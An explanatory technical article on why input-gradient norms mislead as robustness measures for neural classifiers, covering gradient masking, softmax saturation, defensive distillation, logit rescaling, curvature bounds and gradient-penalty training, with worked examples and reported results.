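# Reliability of gradient-based robustness measures under gradient masking and input smoothing

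## What gradient-based robustness measures compute and what they are taken to show

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "truck" to a photograph. Neural networks do this well on ordinary images, but a change too small for a person to notice will often flip the label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust when no such image lies close to the inputs it has to handle. There are far too many small changes to check them all. The input gradient takes much less computation, because software can obtain it in one backward pass through the network. It is the derivative of the model's output, or of its loss (the error score that training reduces), with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. Gradient-based robustness measures reduce this derivative to a number, most often its length,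 which people read as a sign of how easily an attacker could change the label.

### Margin, boundary distance and adversarial risk

A network classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and produces one raw score, or logit, $z_k(x)$ for every class $k$. The class with the highest logit becomes the predicted label $F(x)$. A final softmax step usually turns the logits into probabilities, but it keeps their order and so never changes the label. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, define the logit margin of an input with true label $y$ as

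$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x).$$

The classifier labels an input correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. When the margin is zero, the true class and the highest-scoring other class have equal scores, so the input is on the decision boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes this boundary as having many pieces when there are many classes, one for each pair of classes whose regions touch.

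Margins come in units of score, whereas an attacker works in units of input. The quantity that matters to the attacker is the boundary distance, the length of the smallest change that alters the predicted label:

$$\rho(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)\}.$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) and *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) both define robustness at a point in this way. The formula does not use the true label, so one can also estimate the distance on unlabelled data. The distance depends on the choice of norm $\|\cdot\|$. The $\ell_2$ norm gives the ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives the largest change to any single coordinate. *DeepFool* divides each distance by the length of the image before averaging, so its figure of 0.023 for one CIFAR-10 network means that the distance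 averages 2.3% of the image's length.

Adversarial risk is a property of the classifier over a whole population of inputs. It is the share of inputs that some perturbation within a stated limit $\varepsilon$ causes the classifier to get wrong:

$$R_\varepsilon = \Pr\left[\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } F(X+\delta) \neq Y\right].$$

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this the robust risk and notes that it never falls below the ordinary error rate, since a perturbation of zero is also allowed. It therefore includes every input the model already gets wrong, plus every correctly classified input whose boundary distance is at most $\varepsilon$.

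### The first-order distance estimate

The gradient enters as a way of guessing the boundary distance without searching for the boundary. Take a correctly labelled input and replace the margin near it by its tangent:

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x)\cdot\delta.$$

To reach the boundary, the second term has to cancel the first. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of $\ell_p$ length $r$ can lower the tangent by at most $r\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some perturbation achieves exactly that. The norm with index $q$ is the dual of the norm with index $p$. Setting the largest possible drop equal to the margin and solving for $r$ gives

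$$\hat\rho(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_q}.$$

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives the $\ell_2$ version for a pair of classes as the difference between their logits divided by the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient of that difference.

For a linear classifier, the tangent is the function itself, so the estimate is exact. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves this for any $\ell_p$ norm. For example, if a classifier has two inputs and margin $m(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, the margin at $(2, 1)$ is 5. The gradient is $(3, 4)$, with Euclidean length 5, so the estimated distance is $5/5 = 1$. Moving one unit against the gradient leads to $(1.4, 0.2)$, where the margin is $4.2 + 0.8 - 5 = 0$. If the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate separately, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, $3 + 4 = 7$, and the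 distance is $5/7$, or about 0.71. Lowering both coordinates by $5/7$ also brings the margin to 0.

The choice of norm matters far more in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If the margin is 1 and every component of its gradient has size 0.01, the gradient's Euclidean length is about 0.55 and the estimated $\ell_2$ distance is 1.8. The sum of the components' absolute values is 30.7, so the estimated $\ell_\infty$ distance is only 0.033, or about 8 of the 255 brightness levels of a pixel. Zhao explains that imperceptible perturbations can change the model's prediction because many tiny changes add up when they all move the margin in the same direction.

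In the two-input example, the gradient alone doesn't give a point's distance from the boundary. Its length is 5 everywhere in the plane, both on the boundary and a thousand units away. Multiplying both logits by ten makes the gradient ten times longer but doesn't move the boundary. The distance is the size of the logit difference divided by the gradient's length.

With more than two classes, one should compute the ratio for every rival class and keep the smallest, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do, because the boundary with the runner-up may not be the nearest. For example, if the runner-up's score trails by 1 and the gradient length is 1, its boundary is one unit away, while the boundary with a third class that trails by 2 with a gradient length of 4 is only half a unit away.

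Real networks are curved, so the tangent does not cross zero exactly at the decision boundary. The DeepFool algorithm therefore moves to where the tangent predicts the boundary, takes a new tangent there, and repeats until the label changes. Its inventors say that the procedure is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) confirms that it does, because DeepFool's perturbations often do not meet the boundary at a right angle, as a shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation must.

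### The measures in use

Many published robustness measures leave out the margin and use only a gradient, usually that of the loss. The most common is the average gradient norm, the mean of $\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_2$ over a data set. It is appealing because, to first order, the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the loss gradient, as *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows. Zou and colleagues therefore interpret a larger average as greater sensitivity to perturbation.

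Not everyone reads a large input gradient norm as a sign of fragility. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, expects a large norm in a defended model to signal a loss surface that is far from linear, whose gradients guide attackers poorly. According to *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand attacks, leaves fewer samples with a low average input gradient norm. A higher norm can therefore accompany a more fragile model, one that is merely hard to attack using gradients, or one trained to be robust.

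A related measure, gradient variance under noise, records how much the gradient changes across many copies of an input, each with small Gaussian noise added. Zou and colleagues compute it for the gradient as a whole and for its direction alone, using one minus the cosine between each noisy gradient and the mean direction for the latter. They take high overall variance as a sign of large and changeable gradients, and high directional variance as a sign that an attacker will struggle to find a consistent direction to follow. The second interpretation concerns the difficulty of the attack and does not establish where the decision boundary lies.

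Other measures aim for a lower bound on the size of perturbation needed to change the label. They use a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the margin between the predicted class and any other class can change. If $L$ is a true upper bound on that rate and every margin exceeds $L\varepsilon$, then provably no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change the label. Methods such as the CLEVER score only estimate $L$, using gradients sampled at random nearby points, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) argues that the result is not a lower bound.

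Saliency maps, which come from work on explaining model decisions, display the input gradient as a picture that is brightest where a small change to a pixel would move the score most. SmoothGrad, a popular variant, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Users infer from the map which pixels the decision depends on. If the map is faint, they may also conclude that no small change matters much.

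### Attacks, and what a failed attack leaves open

Instead of computing a gradient figure, one can attack the model and count its errors. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input value by $\varepsilon$ in a single step, following the sign of the gradient to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the input back within the perturbation limit whenever a step exceeds it. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, including PGD variants that adapt as they run. A transfer attack creates adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. Query-based attacks need only the target's outputs. The Square Attack, for instance, alters randomly chosen squares of the image and uses no gradient. Adversarial training uses attacks as a defence by searching for the worst perturbation of each training input and fitting the model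 to the perturbed version.

When an attack succeeds, the distance from the input to the decision boundary can be no greater than the length of the perturbation it found. How tight this upper bound is depends on the attack. For one ImageNet network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average relative perturbation of 0.035 with FGSM and 0.0027 with DeepFool. The difference is thirteenfold, partly because they gave FGSM a single step size for all images.

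A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. An attack is a search, which can miss an adversarial example because it stops too early, gets stuck, or starts from a bad place. Accuracy under attack is therefore usually an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Only a certificate, a proof covering every perturbation within the limit, rules adversarial examples out. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that none can work. They examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

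This condition is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues trace the term to Papernot and colleagues (2017), who applied it to defences whose models lack useful gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier is a simple example. Its label is constant except where it switches, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, even close to a switch. As Goodfellow summarises it, such a defence denies the attacker a useful gradient without making the decision boundary secure. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat accuracy under a particular attack as a stand-in for adversarial risk, and warn that training may improve a model on the stand-in alone.

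An experiment by Zou and colleagues shows the difference within one perturbation limit. They trained the same six-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with ordinary supervised learning and once with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for guessing the correct label. The reward-trained network had a slightly smaller average gradient norm (1.95 against 2.16) and much less stable gradient directions. Under PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 7, its accuracy was 56%, against 5% for the ordinary network. But its accuracy fell to 8% on the adversarial images that PGD had produced from the ordinary network under the same limit. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the limit, but PGD had failed to find them using the reward-trained network's own gradients. The two networks had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack's main PGD variant (16.7% and 15.4%) and under the Square Attack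 (12.0% and 11.6%).

### From a small gradient to a low risk

A small input gradient is usually taken to mean that the decision is stable and adversarial risk is low, and a large one to mean the reverse. This inference combines three claims, any of which can be false when the other two are true.

One claim is that the gradient gives the local slope, meaning the rate at which the score changes over perturbations of the size an attacker would use. A derivative describes infinitely small changes at a single point, so it predicts changes up to the perturbation limit only if the model is close to linear over that range and the software has computed the derivative correctly. A zero gradient is therefore ambiguous. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* attributes vanishingly small gradients to regions far from the boundary where the network's output has levelled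 off, which would suggest robustness. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence that saturates the softmax, driving the loss and its gradient to zero through numerical error even though adversarial examples are nearby.

Gradient length is also used to infer an input's distance from the decision boundary, but that distance is roughly the margin divided by the gradient length, so it depends on both. An input with margin 10 and gradient length 5 is about 2 units from the boundary. Another, with margin 0.1 and gradient length 0.5, is only about 0.2 units away, even though its gradient is ten times smaller. Comparing gradients alone is therefore safe only between inputs, or models, with similar margins.

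The mean distance to the decision boundary does not determine adversarial risk, which is the share of inputs that are misclassified or lie within a threshold distance of the boundary. If every input of one model lies 1 unit from the boundary, while half of another model's inputs lie at 0.1 and half at 1.9, the mean distance is the same. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the first model's correctly labelled inputs are at risk, but half of the second model's inputs are. The threshold also applies to only one norm, and Athalye and colleagues note that training only on $\ell_\infty$ adversarial examples gives limited protection under other measures of distance. Distance is also no help with inputs that the model already gets wrong, because a confidently mislabelled image can have a tiny gradient and lie far from the boundary but still count in full towards the risk.

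## Choosing what to differentiate: loss, probability or logit margin

An input gradient can be taken of the loss, the probability of a class, or the logit margin. All three gradients depend on the scale of the logits. But as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out, multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the classifier's decisions or its adversarial examples.

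The scale of logit margins differs a good deal between ordinary networks. According to *Caliber* (2026), a paper on protecting models against copying, the margins of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 may be ten times those of the lighter MobileNetV2. The paper therefore measures added noise relative to each model's median margin.

### One boundary, three verdicts

Take a classifier with one input and two classes, and an input that lies a distance $d = 0.1$ from the decision boundary. Let the probability of the predicted class be

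$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(kd) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kd}},$$

where $k$ sets the scale. The logit margin is $kd$. It is zero at $d = 0$ whatever the value of $k$, so changing $k$ never moves the boundary. The logit gradient is $k$, the probability gradient is $k\,p(1-p)$, and the gradient of the loss $-\log p$ has size $k(1-p)$.

At $k = 10$ the margin is 1 and $p$ is 0.731, so the probability gradient is $10 \times 0.731 \times 0.269 = 1.97$. At $k = 100$ the margin is 10 and $1-p$ is 0.000045, so the probability gradient falls to 0.0045. At $k = 1000$ it is effectively zero.

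| $k$ | Logit margin | Probability gradient | Loss gradient | Logit gradient | Margin ÷ logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.97 | 2.69 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1000 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1000 | 0.1 |

Someone who takes a small gradient as a sign of robustness would conclude from the probability gradient that the third model is almost impossible to attack, but from the logit gradient that it is a hundred times more fragile than the first. The ratio in the last column gives the true distance in each case.

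The probability gradient rises and then falls as the scale grows. At $k = 1$ it is 0.25, well below its value at $k = 10$, so a small probability gradient can come from a very confident model or a very unconfident one. The ratio also has to be computed on logits. Dividing the gap between $p$ and one half by the probability gradient gives 0.118 at $k = 10$, which is close to the true distance, but 110 at $k = 100$ and about $10^{40}$ at $k = 1000$.

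### Why confident inputs have tiny loss gradients

With several classes, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability $p_y$. In terms of the logits it is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Collecting the terms in $z_y$ gives the form that appears in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*:

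$$\nabla L = -(1 - p_y)\nabla z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \nabla z_j.$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$, so one can share the first term out among them:

$$\nabla L = -(1 - p_y)\sum_{j \neq y} w_j\,\nabla(z_y - z_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_y}.$$

The weights $w_j$ add up to one, so the loss gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the logit differences, multiplied by $-(1 - p_y)$. If one rival class has nearly all the remaining probability, the length of the loss gradient is close to $(1 - p_y)\|\nabla m\|$, where $m$ is the logit margin.

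The factor $1 - p_y$ shrinks roughly exponentially as the margin grows. For a margin gradient of length 1, the loss gradient is 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.000001 at 99.9999% confidence. If 99 out of 100 inputs have the higher confidence and one has a confidence of 50%, that one input contributes almost all of the average gradient norm over the data set. A confidently misclassified input has a factor close to 1, so its loss gradient is almost as large as its margin gradient. A low average may therefore mean little more than that the model is accurate and confident.

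The loss gradient carries some information about an input's distance from the decision boundary. Within one network, the logit scale is fixed, so an input classified with more confidence has a larger logit margin. If the margin's slope is similar across inputs, that input also lies further from the boundary, and ranking the network's inputs by loss gradient can put them in roughly the right order. This reasoning fails when comparing two networks, because one may simply have larger logits.

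### When rounding turns a small gradient into zero

FGSM and the $\ell_\infty$ version of PGD can still work when the gradient is tiny, because they use only the sign of each component. A component of $10^{-30}$ has the same effect as a component of 1. These attacks fail when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero.

Most networks run in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits. Just below 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. With two classes, the true class's probability therefore rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, and software that subtracts this probability from 1 gets zero. The rival's probability stays above zero until the margin reaches about 104, because single precision can represent numbers near zero down to about $10^{-45}$. Between these two margins, the computed gradient is missing its $\nabla z_y$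 term but still includes the rival's, so it can point in the wrong direction. Beyond the second margin, the computed gradient is zero. Double precision, with 64 bits, moves the two limits to about 37 and 745.

Croce and Hein show the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Almost every component of its loss gradient was exactly zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

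Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study how to choose that constant, $c$. Multiplying the logits by $c$ makes the main part of the loss gradient proportional to $c(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the predicted class's probability after scaling. A large $c$ saturates the softmax and makes $1 - p$ tiny, while a very small $c$ shrinks the product directly. The best value lies in between, and their attack recomputes it before every step.

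They also compared different losses within the same 100-step PGD attack. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with a method called neural level sets, kept 79.12% accuracy when PGD used the cross-entropy loss, barely below its ordinary accuracy of 81.30%. Accuracy fell to 40.07% when PGD used the logit margin instead. The rescaled cross-entropy gave 40.12%, so the logit scale accounts for nearly all of the difference. But for the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks they tested under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit, switching from cross-entropy to the margin changed accuracy by less than three points, and for three of them it made the attack slightly weaker.

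Long training can also produce zero gradients. In the experiments of *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, as networks trained for many epochs past their best test loss, their loss gradients became vanishingly small at more and more points away from the decision boundary, and the software computed many of them as zero. FGSM, which the study used to find upper bounds on boundary distance, became much less effective at those points, and the paper advises using a different attack there. The cross-entropy loss probably contributes, because a network that already classifies its training data correctly can keep lowering the loss just by enlarging its logits.

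### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a defence built on small gradients is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. Distillation trains one network on the probabilities that another network outputs. Their version uses a temperature $T$, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so that a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has three steps:

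1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, on the first network's probabilities.
3. Put the second network into use with the temperature set back to 1.

Defensive distillation reduced the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unmodified images dropped by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation also shrank the gradients. Of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 7,908 had an average gradient size below $10^{-40}$ on the distilled network, compared with 8 on the ordinary one. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that the model had become smoother around its inputs and that an attacker would need larger perturbations.

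They start from the claim that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature always shrinks the gradients of the probabilities. That is true when the probabilities are fairly even, but not for inputs the network classifies confidently. Raising the temperature tenfold has the same effect as dividing $k$ by ten, and in the table above the probability gradient grows from 0.0045 to 1.97 when $k$ falls from 100 to 10. They also supposed that the network would stay less sensitive after the temperature returned to 1, because its weights do not change, though they said this needed further analysis. But the logits do not stay fixed during training. To produce confident probabilities at temperature 100, a network has to learn logits about a hundred times larger than at temperature 1. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the logits'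 absolute values added up to 5.8 on average for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one.

Logits of that size give ordinary probabilities at temperature 100 but saturate the softmax at temperature 1, as in the last row of the table above. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) gives greater confidence as the reason for resetting the temperature. Papernot and colleagues ran their networks in single precision, which cannot represent a number as small as $10^{-40}$ to full accuracy, so their gradient measurements had reached the limits of the number format.

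Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax and making two smaller changes. The adapted attack made the distilled network classify 96.4% of images as a chosen wrong digit, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and had to change more pixels. They caution that the comparison is not quite fair because they tuned the attack for distilled networks.

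Skipping the softmax would not have been enough, because the original attack also failed on distilled networks when it used raw logits. It adds up the changes in all the wrong classes' logits, so it gives a rise from −100 to −90 the same weight as a rise from 0 to 10, although only the second could affect the label. Larger logits make this error worse. The attack must instead differentiate the margin between the two logits that compete for the label.

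Carlini and Wagner's next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used an attack built on a difference between logits. The attack succeeded on every image under three measures of distance. As the distillation temperature $T$ varied from 1 to 100, it had practically no correlation (−0.05) with the average distance to an adversarial example. FGSM still did badly against distilled networks after the logits were divided by $T$, and the paper doesn't explain why.

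Unlike the attacks above, the Boundary Attack that Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) used to test distillation in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* needs no gradients. It uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image of random noise that the model already misclassifies, then takes small random steps towards the original image and keeps only those that leave the label wrong, moving along the decision boundary to a point close to the original. Rescaling the logits never changes a label, so it cannot affect this search.

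Each attack's score was the median over images of the perturbation's squared $\ell_2$ length divided by the number of input values. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack scored 0.0036 on the ordinary network and 0.0042 on the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, it scored $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ on the ordinary network and $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ on the distilled one. FGSM failed on both distilled networks.

The scores use squared lengths, so comparing distances requires taking square roots. The median perturbation was 8% longer for the distilled MNIST network and 52% longer for the distilled CIFAR-10 network. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar. The CIFAR-10 difference could be a modest real gain, or the search may have ended further from the nearest boundary point, since any attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Either way, the difference is far smaller than the reduction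 in gradients, which Papernot and colleagues put at a factor of more than $10^{30}$. But the Boundary Attack is slow. On an ImageNet network, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image to converge, whereas DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations.

### The same effect in later models

Saturation has since appeared in language models. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) lowered only the softmax temperature of a film-review classifier at test time. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under a word-swapping attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%. That attack relies on how the probabilities respond to each change, so saturation can also hinder attacks that never compute a gradient.

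The same thing can happen by accident. Raina and colleagues found that normalising the gradients, a common step in adversarial training, made models extremely overconfident. Adding this step to ordinary training raised accuracy under the word-swapping attack to 53.0%. Most of these gains disappeared when they rescaled the temperature before attacking, and they recommend doing so in every robustness evaluation. For images, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that rescaling the logits lowered the measured robust accuracy of a defence that weights training images by their distance from the boundary.

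Some defenders change the scale of the logits on purpose. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defense that multiplies a model's logits by a random factor, so that attackers who can only query the model receive misleading scores. The paper reports up to 80% more robustness against the Square Attack. The defense makes score-based search harder but does not remove any adversarial examples, and the paper states that it does not stop attacks that use only the label.

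### Which quantity to report

The figure to report is the smallest value, over the rival classes, of the logit margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. The margin and the gradient norm are also worth reporting separately, so that readers can see which of them differs between two models. A loss or probability gradient on its own should not be used to compare the robustness of models.

If a report on a two-class model gives only the loss gradient and the probability $p$, readers can often recover the ratio of the margin to the logit gradient. Dividing the loss gradient by $1 - p$ gives the logit gradient, and $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ gives the margin. In the first row of the table, the logit gradient is $2.69/0.269 = 10$ and the margin is $\log(0.731/0.269) \approx 1$, so the distance is again 0.1. This no longer works once $p$ has rounded to 1, so any report that relies on loss gradients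 should state the numerical precision and the share of gradients that are exactly zero.

Croce and Hein proposed an attack loss that divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits does not change this loss, which makes it useful for attacks, but its value does not measure how far an input has to move to change the predicted class.

The ratio, by contrast, is in the units of the input, which must also be stated. Papernot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pixels ranged from −2.22 to 2.62 after preprocessing. A distance of 0.1 is about 2% of that range, but 10% of the range for pixels that run from 0 to 1.

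Dividing the margin by the size of its gradient corrects only for a constant scale. Suppose a model's margin is $d^3$ instead of $d$, where $d$ is the signed distance to the decision boundary. The sign doesn't change, so the boundary and labels stay the same, but the estimated distance becomes $d^3/(3d^2) = d/3$. An input at distance 0.1 appears to be at 0.033. If the margin is the cube root of $d$, the estimate is $3d$ and the same input appears to be at 0.3. Curvature in the margin can therefore make the estimate too small or too large.

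A guarantee needs more than the slope at one point. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves that an input with logit margin $m$ keeps its label within a distance of $m/(2L)$, as long as that distance stays inside a neighbourhood where $L$ limits how fast the logits change. The factor of 2 allows for the true class's logit falling while a rival's rises. The ratio of the margin to its slope uses the slope at the input instead of this limit, so it can overstate the distance if the margin falls more steeply nearby. Where masking makes the gradient zero, the estimated distance is infinite.

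## When gradient magnitude does track robustness

A limit on how sharply the margin curves turns the first-order distance estimate into a guarantee.

### The curvature bound

Let $m$ be the logit margin at an input and $g$ the length of the margin's gradient there. Let $H$ be an upper limit on curvature, meaning how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. A linear model has $H = 0$.

Now move away from the input in a straight line. At the start, the margin falls at a rate of at most $g$. After a distance $t$, the rate can have grown to at most $g + Ht$. Over a distance $r$, the total fall is therefore at most $gr + \tfrac{1}{2}Hr^2$. The label cannot change until the fall reaches $m$, so the boundary is at least as far away as the $r$ that solves $gr + \tfrac{1}{2}Hr^2 = m$:

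$$r = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Hm}}{H}.$$

As $H$ approaches zero, $r$ approaches $m/g$, the first-order estimate.

With $m = 1$ and $g = 2$, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 at $H = 0$, about 0.29 at $H = 10$ and about 0.043 at $H = 1000$. The gradient is the same in all three cases, so the distance also depends on curvature. The smallest figure is tight, since a margin that follows $1 - 2t - 500t^2$ along some line has initial slope 2 and curvature 1000 in absolute value, and reaches zero at about 0.043.

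When curvature is high, the guaranteed distance $r$ is close to $\sqrt{2m/H}$, so the gradient hardly affects it. Halving the gradient from 2 to 1 doubles $r$ at $H = 0$ but increases it by only about 2% at $H = 1000$.

A curvature limit can also show that the boundary is near. In the direction of steepest descent, the margin falls by at least $gr - \tfrac{1}{2}Hr^2$. If $2Hm \le g^2$, this fall reaches $m$ at

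$$r = \frac{g - \sqrt{g^2 - 2Hm}}{H},$$

so an adversarial example exists at or just beyond that distance.

| $H$ (with $m = 1$, $g = 2$) | Boundary is at least this far | Boundary is at most this far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.29 | no limit |
| 1000 | 0.043 | no limit |

Whenever curvature is low enough that $2Hm \le g^2$, the true distance to the boundary lies between 0.83 and 2 times $m/g$. This bound is the strongest argument for using $m/g$ to measure robustness. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies $m$, $g$ and $H$ by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the condition. It does change $H$, which on its own is therefore no better than a raw gradient for comparing models.

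*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) proves both bounds for any $\ell_p$ norm, using the dual norm for the gradient and taking the smallest value over the rival classes. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) earlier obtained an $\ell_2$ guarantee from a curvature limit by solving an optimisation problem for each input.

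The hard part is finding an $H$ that provably holds. Entesari and colleagues build one up layer by layer and add it to the training loss as a penalty. At an $\ell_2$ limit of 36/255 (0.14), they certified 52.1% of CIFAR-10 test images on a six-layer network trained this way. An existing method that uses a Lipschitz constant instead of the local gradient certified 42.7%, though on a network trained differently. On the same architecture with ordinary training, they certified no images. Some of those images may still have had no adversarial example within the limit, because a layer-by-layer bound can be far above the true curvature.

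For another six-layer network, both bounds together place the true accuracy under attack between 47.16% and 49.74%. PGD reduced accuracy to 48.46%, which lowers the upper limit to that figure. Few robustness figures are known this precisely, but the network's accuracy on unmodified images was only 56.19%.

### Training networks to have small gradients

If gradient size affects robustness, a network trained to have small gradients should be harder to attack. Drucker and LeCun introduced this kind of training in the early 1990s, under the name double backpropagation, to help networks generalise. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence. They added the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient to the training loss and trained small convolutional networks on three data sets of digits and letters.

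The penalised networks resisted FGSM examples made on other networks, and at large perturbations they generally did better than adversarially trained ones. But they seemed vulnerable to examples made with their own gradients. This is weak evidence of robustness, since the accuracy tests used only single-step attacks and none of the data sets was difficult. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the one in Zou and colleagues' reward-trained network, where PGD on the network's own gradients missed adversarial examples that a transfer attack found. Ross and Doshi-Velez also warned that explanation methods that smooth the gradient may hide a model's sensitivity.

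Finlay (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derived robustness bounds to justify the input gradient penalty and reported results competitive with adversarial training. Even so, the penalty kept its reputation for being much weaker than adversarial training on large data sets.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, challenged that reputation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a pretrained Swin Transformer, a modern image network, for 100 more epochs on ordinary images only, penalizing the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient. This is the dual norm for an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. For comparison, they trained the same network on adversarial examples from three-step PGD. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three limits and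 the training time per batch.

| Training | Unmodified images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation per batch. A heavier penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by about 1.5 points. Since AutoAttack includes attacks that do not use the cross-entropy gradient, a small loss gradient alone could not have produced these results.

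The penalty works only with the right activation function, the function a network applies to each unit's output. The common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so its slope changes abruptly at zero. As a result, the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each of many small regions and jumps at their edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that earlier attempts failed because these jumps make the penalty non-differentiable in places, so gradient descent may not reduce it.

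In a ResNet-50 trained with the gradient penalty, replacing the ReLUs with the similar but smooth GeLU or SiLU raised AutoAttack accuracy from 6.8% to 30.0% and 30.6%, respectively. With adversarial training, AutoAttack accuracy varied only from 31.6% to 33.4% across the three activations. The gradient penalty also made the ReLU network's accuracy on unmodified images fall to 16.9%, so the training itself had broken down.

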